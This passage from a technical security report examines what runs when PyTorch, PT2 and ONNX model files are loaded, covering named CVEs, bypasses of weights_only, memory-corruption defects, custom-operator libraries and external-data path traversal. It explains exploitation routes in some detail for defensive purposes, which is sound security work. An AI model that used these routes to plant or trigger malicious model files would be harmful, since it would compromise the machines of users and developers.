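PyTorch has also broadened its main warning. In the documentation for version 2.6, it told users never to load untrusted data "in an unsafe mode", which implied that the safe mode was good enough. In the documentation for 2.14, it tells them never to load data from an untrusted source at all. The setting reduces the risk from a file, but PyTorch no longer implies that it makes untrusted files safe to load.

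### CVE-2025-32434: a file that went to another reader

PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier have a vulnerability in `weights_only=True`, catalogued as CVE-2025-32434. *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates it as critical and gives 2.6.0 as the first fixed version. The advisory appeared on 18 April 2025 and credits Ji'an Zhou.

The advisory says that an attacker can run code despite the setting, but does not explain how. Zhou and Lishuo Song explained the cause in their DEF CON talk that August. They had noticed that `torch.load` also accepted TorchScript files, even with `weights_only=True`.

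The problem was that `torch.load` checked the file's format first and passed any TorchScript archive to `torch.jit.load`, bypassing the restricted unpickler. The TorchScript loader then ran the archive's `__setstate__` methods, which can read and write files.

The harmless `counted.pt` file from the TorchScript example shows the difference. In an affected version, loading it with `torch.load("counted.pt", weights_only=True)` would return a module whose `loads` attribute is 1, because the file's own code had added 1 during loading. In version 2.6.0, the same call stops with an error before any of that code runs. (The user also sees a misleading warning that PyTorch is passing the file to `torch.jit.load`, because the code prints this just before it checks the setting.)

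The restricted unpickler had worked as intended, but another reader handled the file, so an attacker did not need to get a forbidden function past the unpickler's allowlist. A review of the unpickler's code alone would not have found the problem.

Version 2.6.0 also refuses files in an old tar-based format when `weights_only=True`. Fedora's patch for version 2.5.1, *CVE 2025 32434 ported.patch*, blocks the tar format but does not change how `torch.load` handles TorchScript. A copy of 2.5.1 with only this patch therefore lacks the protection against TorchScript files in 2.6.0, although the patch carries the same CVE number.

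Backporting the full change is difficult. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who could not upgrade describes trying to add ten separate changes from version 2.6 to version 2.1.2, which caused a series of test errors. Someone replied that a backport to such an old version probably didn't make sense, and that the vulnerability matters only to people who load untrusted models. That is correct, but it doesn't help someone who must load an untrusted model with an old version of PyTorch.

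Other libraries were exposed because they load models through PyTorch. Zhou and Song attacked two of them, transformers and vLLM, which have since released fixes, according to Conference Intel. But some projects that depend on them require one exact version of PyTorch, so their users kept the vulnerable version long after a fixed one was available. Users who upgrade transformers or vLLM should therefore also check their PyTorch version.

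Comparitech reports that in the 2026 attack on OpenSearch, TorchScript files could trigger a memory error even with `weights_only=True`. Comparitech does not give the PyTorch version, so the attack is weak evidence about whether the setting works in current releases. Version 2.6.0 rejects TorchScript archives under this setting, so the researchers must have either used an older version or reached the TorchScript engine another way.

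### CVE-2026-24747: defects in the restricted unpickler

Zhou also found the vulnerability in the restricted unpickler itself that lets a crafted file corrupt memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists it as affecting PyTorch versions before 2.10.0. GitHub's advisory, published on 27 January 2026, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. According to the advisory, the unpickler failed to check some instructions properly and did not compare the recorded size of a tensor's data with the actual size.

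The unchecked instructions were SETITEM and SETITEMS, which carry out the assignment `container[key] = value`. If the container is a dictionary, as in the file for the linear layer, this adds an entry. But Python uses the same notation to change the numbers in a tensor, which writes to the tensor's memory. The unpickler in version 2.6 checks that APPEND is adding to a list but not what SETITEM is changing, so an attacker could use SETITEM on something other than a dictionary and corrupt the program's memory.

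The pickle records that W has six numbers, so at four bytes each, `data/0` should contain 24 bytes. If someone changed the pickle to record 6,000 numbers but left the 24 bytes as they are, a loader that checks the size would detect the mismatch and stop. Without this check, PyTorch could return a tensor that appears to have 6,000 numbers but has memory for only six. A program that used the other 5,994 would read or write memory that belongs to something else.

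An attacker can exploit either defect without calling a forbidden function. A list of permitted functions limits what a pickle can call, but it can't make up for missing checks in the code that reads the file.

Memory corruption is also less predictable for an attacker than a direct call to a Python function, and it may only crash the program. To run code, the attacker has to overwrite specific data in memory, and the location of that data can depend on the operating system and the version of PyTorch. This may be why the advisory describes code execution as a potential result.

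A security tool that relied only on the GitHub advisory could miss the vulnerability, because the advisory lists the affected package as `pytorch`, while Python's public package index lists it as `torch`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) records the same vulnerability under `torch`. Users can also print `torch.__version__` and check that it is 2.10.0 or later.

*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which a file records a large tensor but contains very little data. PyTorch sets aside a small area of memory for it, and reads and writes through the resulting tensor can reach far outside that area. Inga Cherny, a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, found the problem on 22 December 2025 and reported it the next day. The report was closed as out of scope on 29 January 2026, two days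 after the advisory for CVE-2026-24747 appeared.

The flaw Cherny describes closely matches the size error in CVE-2026-24747, so version 2.10.0 probably fixes it. But the article does not mention that CVE or say which versions of PyTorch are vulnerable, so the connection is unconfirmed. It also does not explain why the report was out of scope. Possible reasons are the policy's exclusions and the limits that PyTorch had documented in October, though neither stopped PyTorch from fixing the defects that Zhou reported. A closed report therefore does not show that a problem is harmless or that PyTorch will leave it unfixed.

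Cherny argues that organisations can remain vulnerable even if they turn on `weights_only`, verify checksums and check where their models come from. This is true of `weights_only`. Checksums don't help much either, since a checksum only shows that a file matches the one its publisher described, and the publisher may be the attacker. Checking the source does help, because the attack only works if the victim loads a malicious file.

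### When another library calls torch.load

Many users never call `torch.load` themselves. They load models through a library that calls it for them. If the library passes `weights_only=False`, the new default in PyTorch 2.6 has no effect.

Feng Ning of Innora Security Research disclosed several cases of unsafe deserialization in April 2026. *Unsafe Deserialization in AI/ML Frameworks via torch.load() / yaml.load()* (Ning, 2026) lists PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2, a library for training models, which called `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`. It also lists ModelScope 2.0.0, which had more than 300 code paths that led to `torch.load`, and three other projects.

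For those other projects, Ning's list gives the call only as `torch.load()`. If their code doesn't set `weights_only`, the risk depends on the installed version of PyTorch. The call uses Python's unrestricted unpickler in version 2.5.1 and a restricted one in version 2.6.0. PyTorch Lightning explicitly sets `weights_only` to `False`, so it uses the unrestricted unpickler in both versions.

In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) described how a malicious file could run code through Hugging Face's widely used library of image models. Version 1.0.26 fixes the problem.

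Developers can use TorchFix to find calls to `torch.load` in their own code that do not set `weights_only`. For someone else's library, setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` is more useful because it also overrides an explicit `False`, though some legitimate files will then fail to load. The variable does not affect functions that do not use `torch.load`, including `torch.jit.load` and Python's own `pickle.load`.

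### PT2 archives and torch.export.load

As developers move from TorchScript to `torch.export`, people will increasingly receive models as PT2 archives. Loading one still requires trusting the file, because it can contain compiled code as well as weights.

According to PyTorch's *PT2 Archive Spec* (2025), the archive is a ZIP file with some or all of these parts:

| Part of the archive | What it contains |
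|---|---|
| `models/` | The computation graph, written as JSON |
| `data/weights/` | The raw numbers of each tensor, with a JSON file that describes them |
| `data/constants/` | Constant tensors and custom objects |
| `data/sample_inputs/` | Example inputs, saved with `torch.save` |
| `data/aotinductor/` | Compiled libraries (`.so`), compiled GPU kernels (`.cubin`) and the generated C++ source |

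The compiled files come from AOTInductor, a part of PyTorch that turns a model into machine code in advance to make it run faster. Unlike most model files, a PT2 archive can therefore contain its own kernels, which run directly on the user's processor or graphics card.

A compiled library can make any request to the operating system that the user's account permits, whereas a TorchScript program is limited to PyTorch's operators. The operating system can also run the library's set-up code as soon as a program loads the library, before the model makes a prediction.

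The archive may include the C++ source beside the library, which helps the model's developers see what AOTInductor produced. The source does not help much with a stranger's file, because someone could replace the compiled library without changing the source, and a reader who checked only the source would not notice. The archive also contains a hash for verification, but someone who can change the other files may be able to change the hash too.

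If a developer exports a model without compiling it, the PT2 archive may contain only a graph, tensors and metadata, with no compiled library. Any unzip tool can show whether the archive has `.so` or `.cubin` files. If it has neither, there is no risk from compiled code, but the way `torch.export.load` reads the weights is a separate problem.

In March 2026, a user of the vulnerability database VulDB reported that the function had no option to enforce safe loading. *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026) describes two ways the function could use Python's unrestricted pickle reader. The loader uses pickle if the archive's description of its weights specifies it. The loader can also try the restricted unpickler first and, when that fails, automatically retry with `weights_only=False`, so the error that should protect the user leads to the unsafe reader instead.

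VulDB accepted the report and assigned it CVE-2026-4538, which does not mean that PyTorch agreed with it. NVD's *CVE-2026-4538* records that the project learned of the problem through a pull request (a proposed change to its code) and "has not reacted yet". NVD also describes the attack as requiring a local environment, but this does not protect people who download models, because a file from the internet becomes local once the victim opens it.

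OSV's *PyTorch pt2 Loading deserialization* (2026), last changed on 15 July 2026, still records no response from PyTorch. *PyTorch PT2 Archive RCE via weights_only=False (Post-fix Bypass)*, an undated, anonymous report on Hugging Face, states that `torch.export.load` still read some weights without restriction in version 2.12.0. This is weaker evidence than a statement from PyTorch, but it agrees with the earlier report. Unless PyTorch announces a fix, users of later versions should assume that the function can run code from a pickle.

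Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` may also help with `torch.export.load`. The reports describe calls to `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`, which the variable overrides. In principle, `torch.export.load` would then use the restricted unpickler, though the reports do not mention testing this. The variable would not affect a compiled library in the same archive, so it does not make `torch.export.load` suitable for untrusted files.

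### What a user can conclude from the setting

The answer depends on the function that opens the file and on the version of PyTorch:

| How the file is opened | PyTorch version | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.load` with `weights_only=True` | 2.5.1 and earlier | The setting does not make an untrusted file safe. A TorchScript file can run its own program. |
| `torch.load` with `weights_only=True` | 2.6.0 up to, but not including, 2.10.0 | PyTorch refuses TorchScript files and limits the functions that a pickle can call. A malicious file may still run code by corrupting memory. |
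| `torch.load` with `weights_only=True` | 2.10.0 and later | PyTorch has fixed both of the CVEs that affect this setting. The file can still exhaust memory or exploit an undiscovered defect, and anything the user has added to the list can run. |
| `torch.load` with no value given | 2.5.1 and earlier | An ordinary pickle can run any Python code, unless an environment variable forces the restriction. |
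| `torch.load` with no value given | 2.6.0 and later | The same as `weights_only=True` in that version, unless the program specifies a pickle module or an environment variable turns the restriction off. |
| `torch.load` with `weights_only=False` | Any | The file can run any Python code, unless an environment variable forces the restriction. |
| `torch.jit.load` | Any | The setting does not apply. The file can run its own TorchScript program. |
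| `torch.export.load` | 2.10.0 and later | There is no reliable restriction. Reports describe unrestricted pickle in 2.10.0 and 2.12.0, and the archive may contain compiled code. |
| Another library's loading function | Any | The result depends on which function the library calls and which value it gives. |

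## What runs when an ONNX file is loaded

ONNX lets developers move models between libraries. A developer can train a network in PyTorch, export it as an ONNX file, and run it with an inference engine (a program built to run trained models) such as ONNX Runtime or NVIDIA's TensorRT. The instructions in an ONNX file can do much less than TorchScript code, but the engine does a lot of work on them before it receives any input.

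### Inside the file

An ONNX file is a message in Protocol Buffers (protobuf), Google's binary format for structured data. A separate schema lists the fields a message can have and their types, and the reader puts each piece of data into the matching field. Protobuf has nothing like pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions, which look up a function and call it. An ONNX file contains no pickle or Python code, and a C++ program can read it without Python.

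Written out as text, the file for the linear layer would look roughly like this:

```
ir_version:    10
opset_import:  domain "" (the standard operators), version 21
graph "linear"
    input         X         float, shape (1, 3)
    initializer   A         float, shape (3, 2)    1, 0, 0, 3, 2, 1
    initializer   B         float, shape (2)       1, -1
    node          MatMul    inputs X, A            output M
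    node          Add       inputs M, B            output Y
    output        Y         float, shape (1, 2)
```

ONNX calls a stored weight an initializer. A is the earlier table W with its rows and columns swapped, because X is now on the left of the multiplication. Each node is one step of the calculation and lists the names of an operator, its inputs and its outputs. The Add node receives the result of MatMul because both nodes use the name M for it. A node can also have attributes, which are fixed settings such as the size of the window that a convolution moves across an image.

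ONNX's specification groups operators into sets, each identified by a version number and a domain, which is a name that shows who defined the operators. The standard set has an empty domain. A runtime must support every operator in the sets a model declares, or reject the model. The standard set is at version 28 in release 1.23.0 of the `onnx` package, according to ONNX's *API Reference*. Older models declare older versions, and runtimes keep the old definitions so that these models still work.

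Python's pickle reader looks for a named function anywhere on the user's machine, but ONNX Runtime looks only among the operators it knows. If a file names an operator that the runtime does not have, loading fails. (Users can add custom operators from extra libraries, and a model can keep its weights in separate files. Both bring risks of their own.)

ONNX's specification describes a graph as a "side-effect-free computation". The standard operators only turn tensors into other tensors, so none of them starts a program, writes a file or contacts a server. TorchScript also has a fixed list of operators, but some of them read and write files.

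ONNX graphs can be more complicated than the linear layer. Nodes can't form a cycle, but a control-flow operator can contain a smaller graph and run it repeatedly. A model can also define functions, which are new operators built from existing ones. These features let a file specify a very long calculation, but every step is still an operator that the runtime already implements.

### From file to session

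ONNX Runtime turns a model file into a session, a form of the model that is ready to run. In Python, a user needs only one line, `onnxruntime.InferenceSession("linear.onnx")`. By the time this line finishes, the runtime has gone through six kinds of work:

| Stage | What the runtime does with the linear layer | What it relies on from the file |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Reads the bytes into a protobuf message and builds a graph in memory | Lengths, names and the order of the data |
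| Validation | Checks that MatMul and Add exist in version 21 and that every input has a source | Operator names, versions and connections |
| Type and shape inference | Works out that M and Y have the shape (1, 2) | Shapes, number types, attributes and some stored numbers |
| Graph optimisation | Looks for steps to calculate in advance, remove or merge | The whole graph and the weights |
| Kernel selection | Finds a kernel for each operator on the available hardware | Operator names and number types |
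| Weight preparation | Converts A and B into the form that the kernels need | The weights and their shapes |

Shape inference is more complicated for other operators. Suppose a convolution moves a window 5 pixels wide across an image 28 pixels wide, in steps of 2 pixels and without padding. The output width is (28 − 5) / 2, rounded down, plus 1, or 12. The image width, window width and step size can all come from the file. Each ONNX operator's definition can include its own C++ function for this kind of calculation, so the runtime contains many such functions, and each one must handle any values a file might contain.

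Some of these functions also need stored numbers. Reshape, for example, rearranges a tensor into a shape given by a second tensor. *Move moving weights to memory to the end of Graph::Resolve()*, a change to ONNX Runtime's source code, postponed moving the weights into the runtime's own tensors because shape inference could not read them afterwards.

While creating the session, ONNX Runtime optimises the graph to make the model run faster. All its standard optimisation levels are on by default. Basic optimisations remove unnecessary nodes, merge others and calculate some results in advance. Later ones depend on the hardware; on a CPU, for example, the runtime can merge the linear layer's MatMul and Add into a single operation.

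Between the basic and later optimisations, ONNX Runtime decides which hardware will run each part of the graph. It calls the software for each type of hardware an execution provider. It goes through the available providers in order, assigns each one the parts it can handle, and leaves the rest to a default provider that supports every standard operator. Some providers compile their part of the graph at this point. With NVIDIA's TensorRT, for example, this means that a second large program processes the model during loading.

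The runtime prepares weights at several points. ONNX Runtime's *Make sure TRT EPs can loads models when initializers in memory* moved one conversion to an early part of graph optimisation, before the runtime divides up the graph. *Fusing Initializers with Graph Transforms* added another conversion for processors that can't calculate with 16-bit numbers. It converts stored 16-bit weights to 32 bits once, when the user creates the session, instead of for every prediction.

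### Constant folding

Constant folding, one of the basic optimisations, runs part of the model's calculation at load time. If all of a node's inputs are stored in the file, its result will be the same for every prediction, so the runtime calculates it once and replaces the node with the result.

The following program makes a model with two additions. The first adds two stored tensors, C and D, and the second adds the result to the user's input X:

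```python
import onnx
import onnxruntime as ort
from onnx import TensorProto, helper, numpy_helper

FLOAT = TensorProto.FLOAT
graph = helper.make_graph(
    nodes=[
        helper.make_node("Add", ["C", "D"], ["S"]),    # stored + stored
        helper.make_node("Add", ["X", "S"], ["Y"]),    # input + result
    ],
    name="folding",
    inputs=[helper.make_tensor_value_info("X", FLOAT, [2])],
    outputs=[helper.make_tensor_value_info("Y", FLOAT, [2])],
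    initializer=[
        helper.make_tensor("C", FLOAT, [2], [1.0, 2.0]),
        helper.make_tensor("D", FLOAT, [2], [10.0, 20.0]),
    ],
)
model = helper.make_model(
    graph, opset_imports=[helper.make_opsetid("", 21)], ir_version=10)
onnx.save(model, "folding.onnx")

options = ort.SessionOptions()
options.graph_optimization_level = ort.GraphOptimizationLevel.ORT_ENABLE_BASIC
options.optimized_model_filepath = "folded.onnx"
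ort.InferenceSession("folding.onnx", options,
                     providers=["CPUExecutionProvider"])

folded = onnx.load("folded.onnx").graph
print([n.op_type for n in folded.node])
# ['Add']
print({t.name: numpy_helper.to_array(t).tolist() for t in folded.initializer})
# {'S': [11.0, 22.0]}
```

The program creates a session but never gives it an input. It also sets `optimized_model_filepath` so that ONNX Runtime saves the optimised graph, which shows what happened during loading. The original `folding.onnx` has two Add nodes and the tensors C and D, while the saved `folded.onnx` has one Add node and a tensor S that contains 11 and 22. The runtime must have added C and D while it created the session. It used its ordinary addition kernel to do this. The second addition could not run because X had no value.

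The runtime also treats the result of a folded node as a stored tensor, so it can then fold the next node that uses it. Someone who writes an ONNX file can therefore make a long chain of calculations run at load time, and can choose both the operators and the numbers. The runtime leaves some operators, such as those that generate random numbers, until inference time.

Constant folding can call only operators that calculate tensors, whereas a TorchScript `__setstate__` method can call an operator that writes a file. The worst a folded calculation can do is use up time and memory, unless a kernel has a defect. An attacker can trigger such a defect before the user makes a prediction.

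ONNX Runtime's developers fixed a kernel that selected entries from a tensor by position but did not reject negative positions, so it could return data from unrelated memory. In the reported case, the position came from the user's input at inference time. During constant folding, when the model is loaded, a similar kernel can receive all its inputs from the file.

The code around the kernels can also have bugs. ONNX Runtime's *Fix non-deterministic constant folding output* describes one dating from version 1.24.1. Some operators, including Reshape, return a tensor that shares memory with their input. The runtime kept such a tensor but later released its memory, so the model calculated with whatever that memory held next. The developers found the bug through wrong answers and did not describe it as a security problem, but using memory after releasing it is a common source of security problems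 in C++ programs.

ONNX Runtime has also had a defect in how it prepares weights with DirectML, Microsoft's system for running models on graphics cards in Windows. Its developers found that a tensor in the file could declare more data than it contained, much like the mismatch in PyTorch's CVE-2026-24747. ONNX Runtime read past the end of the data and still created the session without an error. It now rejects such files.

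Users can turn off constant folding by setting the optimisation level to `ORT_DISABLE_ALL`. This makes models slower, and the runtime still has to parse the file, infer shapes and prepare the weights at load time.

### Defects in parsers and shape inference

A standard ONNX model, with no custom operators and no separate weights files, leaves an attacker with few options. To run code at load time, the attacker has to find a defect in the software that reads the file. Researchers published three relevant defects in the summer of 2026:

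| Defect | Software | Stage | Possible consequence | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDI-26-591 | TensorRT | Parsing | The file runs code | Probably 11.0 |
| ZDI-26-592 | TensorRT | Parsing of Slice operators | The file runs code | Probably 11.0 |
| CVE-2026-14647 | `onnx` library | Shape inference | The program reads memory outside the model's data | 1.22.0 |

TensorRT prepares models for NVIDIA's graphics cards. Its parser decodes the protobuf message and translates each ONNX operator into TensorRT's own operations. Both TensorRT defects are in this parser, so an attack can succeed before the model is ready to make predictions. A developer who only converts an ONNX file for use on another machine is also at risk.

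Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in TensorRT's ONNX parser, which copied data from the file into a fixed-size buffer without checking that the data would fit.

The second flaw involves Slice, an operator that takes part of a tensor, such as the first ten rows of a table. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Improper Validation of Array Index* (2026) reports that the parser did not properly check values in the file and could write past the end of an array. In both cases, an attacker can use the misplaced write to run code with the permissions of the program that opened the file.

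Seiji Sakurai found both defects. Zero Day Initiative reported them to NVIDIA on 15 April 2026 and published them on 24 August. NVIDIA has released an update, but the two advisories give no version or CVE number. They refer to an NVIDIA security bulletin that also covers CVE-2026-24238, a TensorRT defect of the same type as the Slice problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-24238* (2026) lists 11.0 as the first fixed version.

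The other defect is harder to match to a CVE entry, because NVIDIA disclosed more than one overflow of this type in July. OSV's *CVE-2026-24272* (2026) describes one and also gives 11.0 as the fixed version. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24268* (2026) describes another, lists versions up to 10.16.1 as affected, and rates the severity 7.8 out of 10. As of 15 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks that used this second overflow. Whichever entry is correct, TensorRT users should upgrade to 11.0 or later.

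CVE-2026-14647 is less serious. The function that works out output shapes for convolution and pooling operators can read outside the memory it should use. This can crash a program or expose data, but it does not overwrite anything, so an attacker can't use it alone to run code. Red Hat's *Bug 2497075 (CVE-2026-14647)* (2026) classes it as information disclosure. *CVE-2026-14647* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, scores it 4.3 and 2.1 out of 10 under two versions of the same rating system and warns that a working exploit is public.

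Each ONNX file declares its own operator-set version, so an attacker can choose which version of a function will process the file. This leaves old code open to attack even though almost no new model needs it. OSV's *CVE-2026-14647* (2026) lists eight functions that the patch changed, and five of them exist only for older operator sets.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55726* (2026) lists versions of `onnx` before 1.22.0 as affected. Upgrading that package may not be enough, because ONNX Runtime includes its own copy of the shape-inference code. In July 2024, the developer liqunfu (2024) had to copy ONNX's fix for an out-of-bounds read in the same family of functions into ONNX Runtime. Anyone who runs models with ONNX Runtime should therefore check that their version also includes the 2026 patch.

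The code that reports errors can also have defects. *Out of bounds read due to lack of string termination in assert* (2024), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes one in versions 1.1.0 to 1.15.0 of the ONNX library. When a check failed and the error message reached 2,048 characters, the library could read past the end of the text. Refusing a malformed model is still safer than loading it, but the library has to process the file before it can refuse it.

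Updates can fix all of these defects, so the risk of using standard ONNX models depends mainly on the quality of the inference engine and how quickly the user installs updates.

### What the ONNX project covers

In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues found no explicit security claims in ONNX's documentation. The project has since published a security assurance case, a document that sets out what its developers try to guarantee and how. The version released in August (ONNX, 2026) covers the core library and the Python package that contains it.

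The ONNX project's main aim is memory safety, meaning a malicious file should not make the library read or write outside the memory set aside for it. This covers parsing files, validating models, inferring types and shapes, and converting models to another operator-set version. The project also aims to stop a model from using external data paths to read files outside its own folder. It bans shell commands in the core library and enforces this with code review and automated analysis.

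The developers leave several things out:

- A file may use up the computer's time or memory, and users have to guard against this themselves.
- The project does not yet consider its reference implementation, a simple runtime for testing models, safe for production use with untrusted inputs.
- Validation is a best effort. A model can pass `onnx.checker.check_model` and still contain nodes that break the ONNX specification.
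- Loading a file does not run the checker, so a program that needs validation has to call it separately.

The ONNX assurance case does not cover inference engines such as ONNX Runtime and TensorRT. Most people run their models with an engine, so the ONNX project makes no guarantee about most of what happens during session creation. The two TensorRT defects do not contradict the assurance case, because NVIDIA is responsible for TensorRT. CVE-2026-14647 does show the core library falling short of the assurance case's aims, because its shape inference is supposed to be memory-safe.

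Another failure appeared in the month the document was released. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3587* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds read in the version converter's code for Gemm, an operator that can perform the whole linear layer in one step. The converter read a tensor's second dimension without checking that the tensor had two dimensions. In ordinary builds of the library, the program continues without an error, so a user would not notice. The severity is low, at 3.3 out of 10.

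The developers test the library by fuzzing, which means feeding it many malformed files to find crashes. They describe this work as early-stage, but it already covers the model loader, checker, shape inference and version converter. They will probably find more defects of this kind as the testing improves. The assurance case is useful mainly because researchers can learn from it that the project will treat such defects as vulnerabilities, whereas PyTorch's policy doesn't count much of what an untrusted TorchScript file can do as a vulnerability.

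### Why studies disagree about ONNX

Zhao and colleagues (2024) class ONNX as secure, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) lists it with pickle among the formats open to code injection. The two groups are considering different routes to code execution.

Zhao and colleagues assess whether a format supports arbitrary code. They class ONNX as secure because it limits a model to predefined operations and can't create arbitrary Python objects. This is correct for code execution that a format allows by design, as long as the model uses only standard operators. But ONNX also supports custom operators, and they class TensorFlow's SavedModel as partly vulnerable for supporting them. Their classification also doesn't cover defects in the software that reads the file, such as those in TensorRT.

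Casey, Damian and colleagues define the danger as code in a file that runs when a program loads the file. ONNX does not fit this definition, and the sources they cite do not show otherwise. One is a paper about pickle from 2011, before ONNX existed. The other is the 2024 study by Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, in which the command hidden in an ONNX file runs only if the victim separately executes it.

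That study counted 1,901 of 1,919 ONNX files as exploited because the researchers' own script ran the hidden command after loading each file. The researchers suggest that an attacker could persuade a victim to run a similar script by claiming that the model needs it to work.

Classifying ONNX as unsafe raises the study's main figure, that 59% of the model files in its sample (13,466 of 22,834) used unsafe formats. If the 1,919 ONNX files are not counted as unsafe, the share falls to about 51%. ONNX also accounts for almost a quarter of the 8,329 unsafe files that Hugging Face's scanner failed to flag. The scanner looks for dangerous pickle imports, and an ONNX file has none.

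Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution through ONNX unlikely because its set of operators is limited, but they note that external libraries can extend that set.

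## Libraries and outside files that an ONNX model can name

An ONNX model can depend on custom operators from extra libraries and on weights stored in separate files, known as external data. The application decides which library to load, but the model contains the path to its weights. Most published flaws concern external data, although a malicious library could do far more damage.

### Custom operators

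Developers write custom operators when the ONNX standard lacks something they need, such as a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for a language model. In the graph, a custom operator looks like any other node, but its kernel is in a native library, a file of machine code that usually ends in `.dll` on Windows or `.so` on Linux. The application has to register this library before it creates the session:

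```python
options = ort.SessionOptions()
options.register_custom_ops_library("/opt/ops/custom_ops.so")
session = ort.InferenceSession("model.onnx", options)
session.run(None, {"X": x, "Y": y})
```

ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators* describes the functions that the library provides. They run at different moments:

| Moment | Code from the library that runs |
|---|---|
| Registration | Any set-up code that the operating system runs when it loads the library, then `RegisterCustomOps`, which adds the library's operators to the session options |
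| Session creation | Functions that describe each operator, such as its number of inputs, and `CreateKernel`, which prepares a kernel for a node |
| Inference | `Compute`, which calculates the node's outputs |

The library's code starts running before ONNX Runtime opens `model.onnx`, so a malicious library can do harm even if the model is harmless. `RegisterCustomOps` is only supposed to add operators, but it is machine code that runs with all the permissions of the process, and ONNX Runtime can't check what else it does.

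A model file alone normally can't supply this code. A node in the file gives the operator's name, but the path to the library appears only in the application's own call. OffSecML, a wiki of attack techniques for machine learning, describes a demonstration operator that creates files on the victim's machine. The wiki calls the technique difficult to deploy remotely, because the attacker also has to get the library onto that machine.

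An attacker can solve this problem by publishing the model and the library together, with a short script that registers the library and loads the model. A user who runs the script runs the attacker's machine code. Being asked to run it would not look strange, because a legitimate model with custom operators also fails to load without its library. An application might also read the library's path from a configuration file, and if that file comes with the model, the attacker chooses the library.

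Even a trustworthy library increases the attack surface, because its kernels process attributes and tensors supplied by an untrusted model. For example, ONNX Runtime's documentation includes an operator called `OpenVINO_Wrapper`, whose attributes contain a complete second model in the format of OpenVINO, another inference engine. If an application has registered the library, the kernel rebuilds this model in memory and runs it with OpenVINO. Someone who lists the nodes of the ONNX graph would see a single operator and none of the second model's nodes.

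### The Python operator

ONNX Runtime once had an operator, PyOp, that ran Python code. A PyOp node in the model named a Python module and class, and could also supply text values for setting up the object. The runtime then called the class's `compute` method during inference. The model therefore determined which Python code ran, much as a pickle does, but the code had to be on the user's machine already.

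To use PyOp, a developer had to compile ONNX Runtime with the option `--enable_language_interop_ops` and copy the Python file into a folder that Python searches for modules, according to ONNX Runtime's *How to use the Python Operator (PyOp)*. The page now marks the feature as "deprecated and no longer supported". Sun's *Delete pyop* removed the build option because its code was incompatible with the latest version of NumPy and only one macOS test pipeline still used it. PyOp is therefore a concern only for people who run an old custom build.

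Developers can still write an operator in Python with a separate package, ONNX Runtime Extensions. ONNX Runtime's *Creating custom operators using Python functions* gives the example of a function that inverts a matrix. The application defines the function and marks it with `@onnx_op`, and the model refers to it by its operator name, `Inverse`. The model can call only functions that the application has offered in this way. (The package also has a class named `PyOp`, so the name alone does not show that a program uses the old feature.)

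### Precompiled parts of a model

A model can also contain parts that someone has already compiled for a particular chip. ONNX Runtime normally does this work while it creates the session, but for a large language model on a neural processing unit it can take tens of minutes. ONNX Runtime's *OnnxRuntime EP Context Cache Feature Design* describes how a developer can save the compiled result, often called a blob, and load it directly next time. A node called `EPContext` then replaces the original operators. For the linear layer on a Qualcomm chip, it might look like this:

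```
node    EPContext             domain "com.microsoft"
        source                "QNN"
        embed_mode            0
        ep_cache_context      "linear_qnn.bin"
```

`source` identifies the execution provider that should load the blob, here Qualcomm's QNN. `ep_cache_context` holds a path relative to the model file if `embed_mode` is 0, or the blob itself if `embed_mode` is 1.

`EPContext` is built into ONNX Runtime, so the application does not have to register a library for it. A stranger's ONNX file can therefore supply its own compiled code, although this code is for an accelerator chip and the application must have enabled the matching provider. During session creation, the provider passes the code to the chip maker's software. With ONNX Runtime's *Nvidia TensorRT RTX Execution Provider*, that software finishes compiling the code for the user's graphics card at this stage.

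The harm a malicious blob could do depends on the chip maker's software. Under ONNX Runtime's design, this software should reject blobs made for an incompatible driver or software version, but that check does not establish who made them. A reviewer can't see the original MatMul and Add in the graph and would need the chip maker's tools to examine the blob. Asking for the original ONNX model and compiling it locally is safer.

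ONNX Runtime's developers are making blobs easier to distribute. *Model Package Support* introduces folders that contain several compiled versions of a model, and the runtime picks the one that best suits the user's hardware. Two people who load the same package may therefore run different blobs, so a test on one person's machine may be of little use to the other.

The attributes of an `EPContext` node can also make the runtime open the wrong file. TensorRT can save a compiled model without its weights and later refill it from the original ONNX file, which the node names. ONNX Runtime's *Fix path traversal in TensorRT EP RefitEngine* describes how the developers had deliberately turned off the check on that file's path in most places. In one of the two affected providers, a reversed condition also turned it off for models loaded from a file, where it mattered most. The check is now always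 on, but before the fix a malicious model could potentially make the runtime read any file the user could read.

### How external data works

A protobuf message can't exceed 2 GB, so large ONNX models keep their weights in separate files. The model file then records where to find each tensor. If the linear layer kept its weights in a file called `linear.data`, the entries would be:

```
initializer   A    location "linear.data"    offset 0     length 24
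initializer   B    location "linear.data"    offset 24    length 8
```

`location` is a path relative to the model's folder, `offset` is the position of the tensor's first byte, and `length` is its size in bytes. To load B, the reader opens `linear.data`, skips A's 24 bytes, and reads the next 8.

The model's author chooses all three values. In a path, `..` means the folder above. If the model is in `/home/ana/models/linear`, the location `../notes.txt` refers to `/home/ana/models/notes.txt`. A loader that doesn't check the path would read that file and treat its bytes as weights.

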